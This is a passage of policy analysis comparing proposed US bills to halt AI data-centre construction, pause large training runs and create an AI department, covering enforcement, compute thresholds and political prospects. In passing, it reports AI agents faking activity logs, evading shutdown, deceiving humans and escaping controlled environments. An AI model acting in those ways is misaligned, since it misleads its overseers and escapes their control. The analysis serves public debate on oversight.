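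Sanctions are the weakest part of S. 4214's enforcement. The bill contains no fine or prison term for a company that builds anyway. The Energy Department could make "future permitting" depend on compliance, but counties, state agencies and utilities issue most of the permits, and the bill does not explain how the department would control those permits. The government could ask a court to order the work stopped, but a company loses tens of millions of dollars for every month of delay at a large site, so the order would have to come quickly to be effective.

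### The export ban

A domestic moratorium alone would encourage companies to build abroad. To prevent this, S. 4214 would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

Sanders's ban would reach much further than current export controls, which mostly concern China and other rivals. It would cover all semiconductors and every product that contains an integrated circuit, including storage systems and network switches, if the buyer wanted them for AI. It would also apply to allies. The EU comes closest to having comparable laws, but the AI Act does not require government approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, and no EU law gives every affected community a veto over data centres. If the Commerce Department read "comparable" strictly, American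 companies could not supply new AI data centres anywhere.

Foreign owners would keep the chips they already had and could buy from suppliers outside American control, such as Huawei. The ban would slow construction more in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, which depend on American chip designs, than in China, which is already replacing them.

### Training at existing sites

The moratorium would not stop training runs, because developers with access to finished clusters could continue to use them. A site with 1,000 MW of computing equipment, about the size of New Carlisle in Indiana, could perform roughly $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days using H100s, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Developers could also combine several sites for one run, or use better algorithms to get more from the same hardware.

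The effect of a construction moratorium would come later. Epoch AI has found that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months. If that continues, the largest site will have almost eleven times as much capacity in two years. A moratorium that also covered chip replacement would hold the largest site at its present capacity. Developers would then have to divide a fixed amount of capacity between training new models and serving customers, and some would probably train less.

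S. 4214 is therefore a way to slow the growth of AI over several years. It would do little about dangers from models that developers can already train. It would delay dangers from models that need ten times as much compute, though by less if algorithms improve quickly. The bill would be fairly easy to monitor because satellite images show construction cranes and cooling towers but not training runs.

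### Pausing training above $10^{25}$ FLOP

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their other bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of less powerful but still advanced systems.

The definition of superintelligence became narrower in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Under the definition in their 23 September press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system would have to exceed human performance across most domains. Under the earlier wording, the developer of a current general-purpose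 model could have had trouble showing that the model did not match people across a broad range of tasks. Both versions also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its scores on ordinary tests.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would cover systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same compute threshold to decide which developers must assess their models' risks.

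A developer needs about 3,200 H100s to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision. With cooling, they draw 5 to 6 MW. About 800 Rubin GPUs can do the same on roughly 2 MW.

Sites of that size are too small to fall under the Texas grid rules, the local caps or the equipment test in S. 4214. A company that ignored the pause could hide a run in an ordinary commercial data centre, and its electricity bill would not reveal the run. The run would take about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. The department would therefore have to watch far more organisations than the handful that train frontier models, or rely on cloud companies to report large customers.

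According to Stan, the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The staffing condition gives considerable power to whoever controls appointments and budgets. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and adopting weak rules. Senators could prolong it by delaying confirmation of the department's head, and Congress could underfund the department.

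Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Small specialised models would mostly stay below the threshold. Because the sponsors describe a pause in development, companies could presumably keep running their existing large models, but training one of them further would probably count as developing an advanced system.

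### Charters, plans and approvals

After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department.

No other American proposal described so far would require a government decision before training begins. S. 5616, the Senate bill of 2024, would have let an office block only the release of models, and Biden asked for training plans only from bidders for federal land. The department would have no model to test when it made its first decision, so it would have to rely on the amount of compute, the developer's security and the developer's record with earlier models. It would learn what the model can do only as training went on.

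The sponsors want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", including unreleased prototypes. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Removal is technically uncertain because a model trained to stop showing a behaviour in tests may still be capable of it.

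The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call gives three examples: helping someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. Casar's statement supports Roll Call's account, since he said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs in July, so if the bill does ban any model that can deceive people, it might cover models already in use.

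The sponsors' one-page summary does not mention data centres, chips or the owners of clusters. The department could ask the developer for records of each run, and a developer that owns its cluster could supply them all. If the developer rents its cluster, the department would also need the right to obtain records from the cloud company, and to enter the building if it wanted to check what was running. Sanders's own moratorium bill contains suitable subpoena and inspection powers, but gives them to the Energy Department for other purposes.

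The penalties are the harshest of any proposal on AI hardware or models described here. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. That threat is more believable against a small laboratory than against Google, which a court would hesitate to dissolve over one training run. Fines that grow with a company's revenue, like those in the AI Act, would be easier to impose.

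| | S. 4214 | S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|
| What it would stop first | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Developing systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations |
| What ends the halt | A new law from Congress | A staffed department with rules in place |
| Training at existing sites | Continues | Stops above the threshold |
| New buildings | Stop | Not part of the sponsors' summary |
| Who would enforce it | Energy and Commerce Departments | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
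| Penalties | None set for building | Prison and dissolution of companies |

### The arguments over a national halt

The main argument against both bills is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead and still face the dangers of advanced AI. President Trump made the case at the United Nations in September, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement.

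This argument is much stronger against S. 5493 than against the moratorium, S. 4214. S. 5493 would halt American developers' advanced training on the first day. S. 4214 would let them keep the world's largest clusters and continue training on them, so their lead would shrink only as other countries built more.

In the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Sanders responding with a Cold War precedent, praising Ronald Reagan for negotiating a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. S. 5493 would direct the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Reagan and Gorbachev, however, agreed that both sides would destroy missiles, and each country's inspectors checked the other. The comparison therefore supports a negotiated limit better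 than it supports an American pause that starts before any talks succeed. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

The findings in S. 4214 quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of slowing down, but both made their support conditional. Hassabis wanted to know that other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei wanted other countries to slow down too. Neither quotation supports a halt by the United States alone.

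The sponsors argue more convincingly against leaving the matter to the companies. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

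OpenAI paused training with its most capable models later in September, which shows that a company can act on a promise to pause, but it alone decided when to resume. Anthropic had already weakened its promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that fears falling behind has a reason to keep training even when it thinks everyone should stop, and only a rule that binds its competitors removes that reason.

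Some employees of AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed S. 5493. Scholz, who spoke only for himself, considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements are too few to establish how common the view is among their colleagues.

Some groups that share Sanders's concerns want a different law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He has separately urged Trump and President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

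Another objection, which applies only to S. 4214, is that the bill combines model safety with union jobs, subsidies, electricity prices and the climate. Any one of these issues can attract supporters, but it can also drive others away. The politics of data centres partly justify the risk. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both oppose data centres. In a poll cited by the Los Angeles Times, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier. But a better cooling system can satisfy people who object to water use. If companies met such demands, much of the support for the moratorium could disappear before Congress had settled anything about dangerous models.

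### Milder federal proposals

Other federal measures would let construction and training continue while developers provide information or adopt internal safeguards. They differ mainly in when they take effect.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in 2025. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives its threshold as more than $10^{26}$ operations, which the Energy Secretary could propose to redefine. The Energy Department would set up a programme to evaluate advanced systems within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to give it information, including details of their models' architecture and training.

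A company that had not complied could not deploy its system. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis from a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, explains that the programme would use the disclosures to prepare recommendations for Congress. The ban on deployment depends on disclosure, so a developer that fully reported alarming results would have complied. The ban would probably not apply to a model its developer never meant to deploy.

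If Congress passed both S. 2938 and S. 4214, the Energy Department would hold reports on every large AI site and details of how developers trained the largest models. It could ask a developer where it trained a model, because "detailed information regarding the training" reasonably includes the location, and compare the answer with the site's energy use. It would also have inspectors who could visit the site. Congress would still need to let officials use site inspections to answer questions about models, but that is a much smaller step than creating a new department.

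The FRONTIER Act applies at an earlier stage of development than S. 2938. Under the July 2026 text from Rep. Trahan's office, a company can become a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The bill defines a "frontier AI framework" as the documented protocols a company uses to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has a similar definition, and it too regulates the developer rather than the cluster's owner. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had not settled their disagreement over state laws by December.

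Trump has preferred voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord's commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

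An external auditor could be useful even without legal force, because it might notice problems that a company's own staff miss. The signatories include several companies that own large clusters, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which also build very large sites. An auditor working for a developer would need the landlord's permission to examine records that the developer does not hold.

| Measure | Point at which it acts | What the government or auditor gets | Status |
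|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Before construction or upgrading | Environmental, financial and labour data on each site | Referred to committee, March 2026 |
| S. 5493 | Before training, during it and before release | Development plans, monitoring and a decision on release | Introduced September 2026 |
| S. 2938 | Before deployment | Details of the model and its training | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | From the start of a large training run | Safety framework, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced July 2026 |
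| White House Accord | When the company chooses | Whatever the company agrees to show its auditor | Signed September 2026, voluntary |

### Prospects after the November elections

All the bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. The Los Angeles Times had given S. 5493 "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, so the elections removed one obstacle.

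The elections did not solve S. 4214's problems. In April 2026, Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) still listed no cosponsors, and the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Republicans did not prevent Democratic senators from signing it. Voters have since opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure, which may make some senators more willing to support the bill. But those voters rejected particular sites near their homes, and a senator can support their right to do so without supporting a national halt to construction.

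Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate, which requires some Republican support. President Trump, who has vowed not to restrain the industry, could then veto the bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Enacting a training pause over his veto before he leaves office in January 2029 would require an extraordinary shift in opinion. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but with worse consequences, might produce such a shift, though no one can count on that happening.

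The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has better prospects because it has a sponsor from each party and would require only disclosure from developers. But Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists it as still in the Commerce Committee, so support from both parties has not been enough to get it a vote. The FRONTIER Act also began with a sponsor from each party. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

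Congress could also attach a single provision from one of these bills to a bill that has to pass, as the sponsors of the chip bills are trying to do with the annual defence bill. The site reports in S. 4214 are a good candidate. They overlap with the environmental reports that Beyer and Markey proposed, and adding a line on chips and major tenants would be little extra work for the operator.

The new majorities can also get some information without passing a bill, because congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which the president cannot veto. From January, a committee could order a developer to disclose where it trained a particular model, on how many chips and under whose control, and order the owner of the site to produce its records of that training run.
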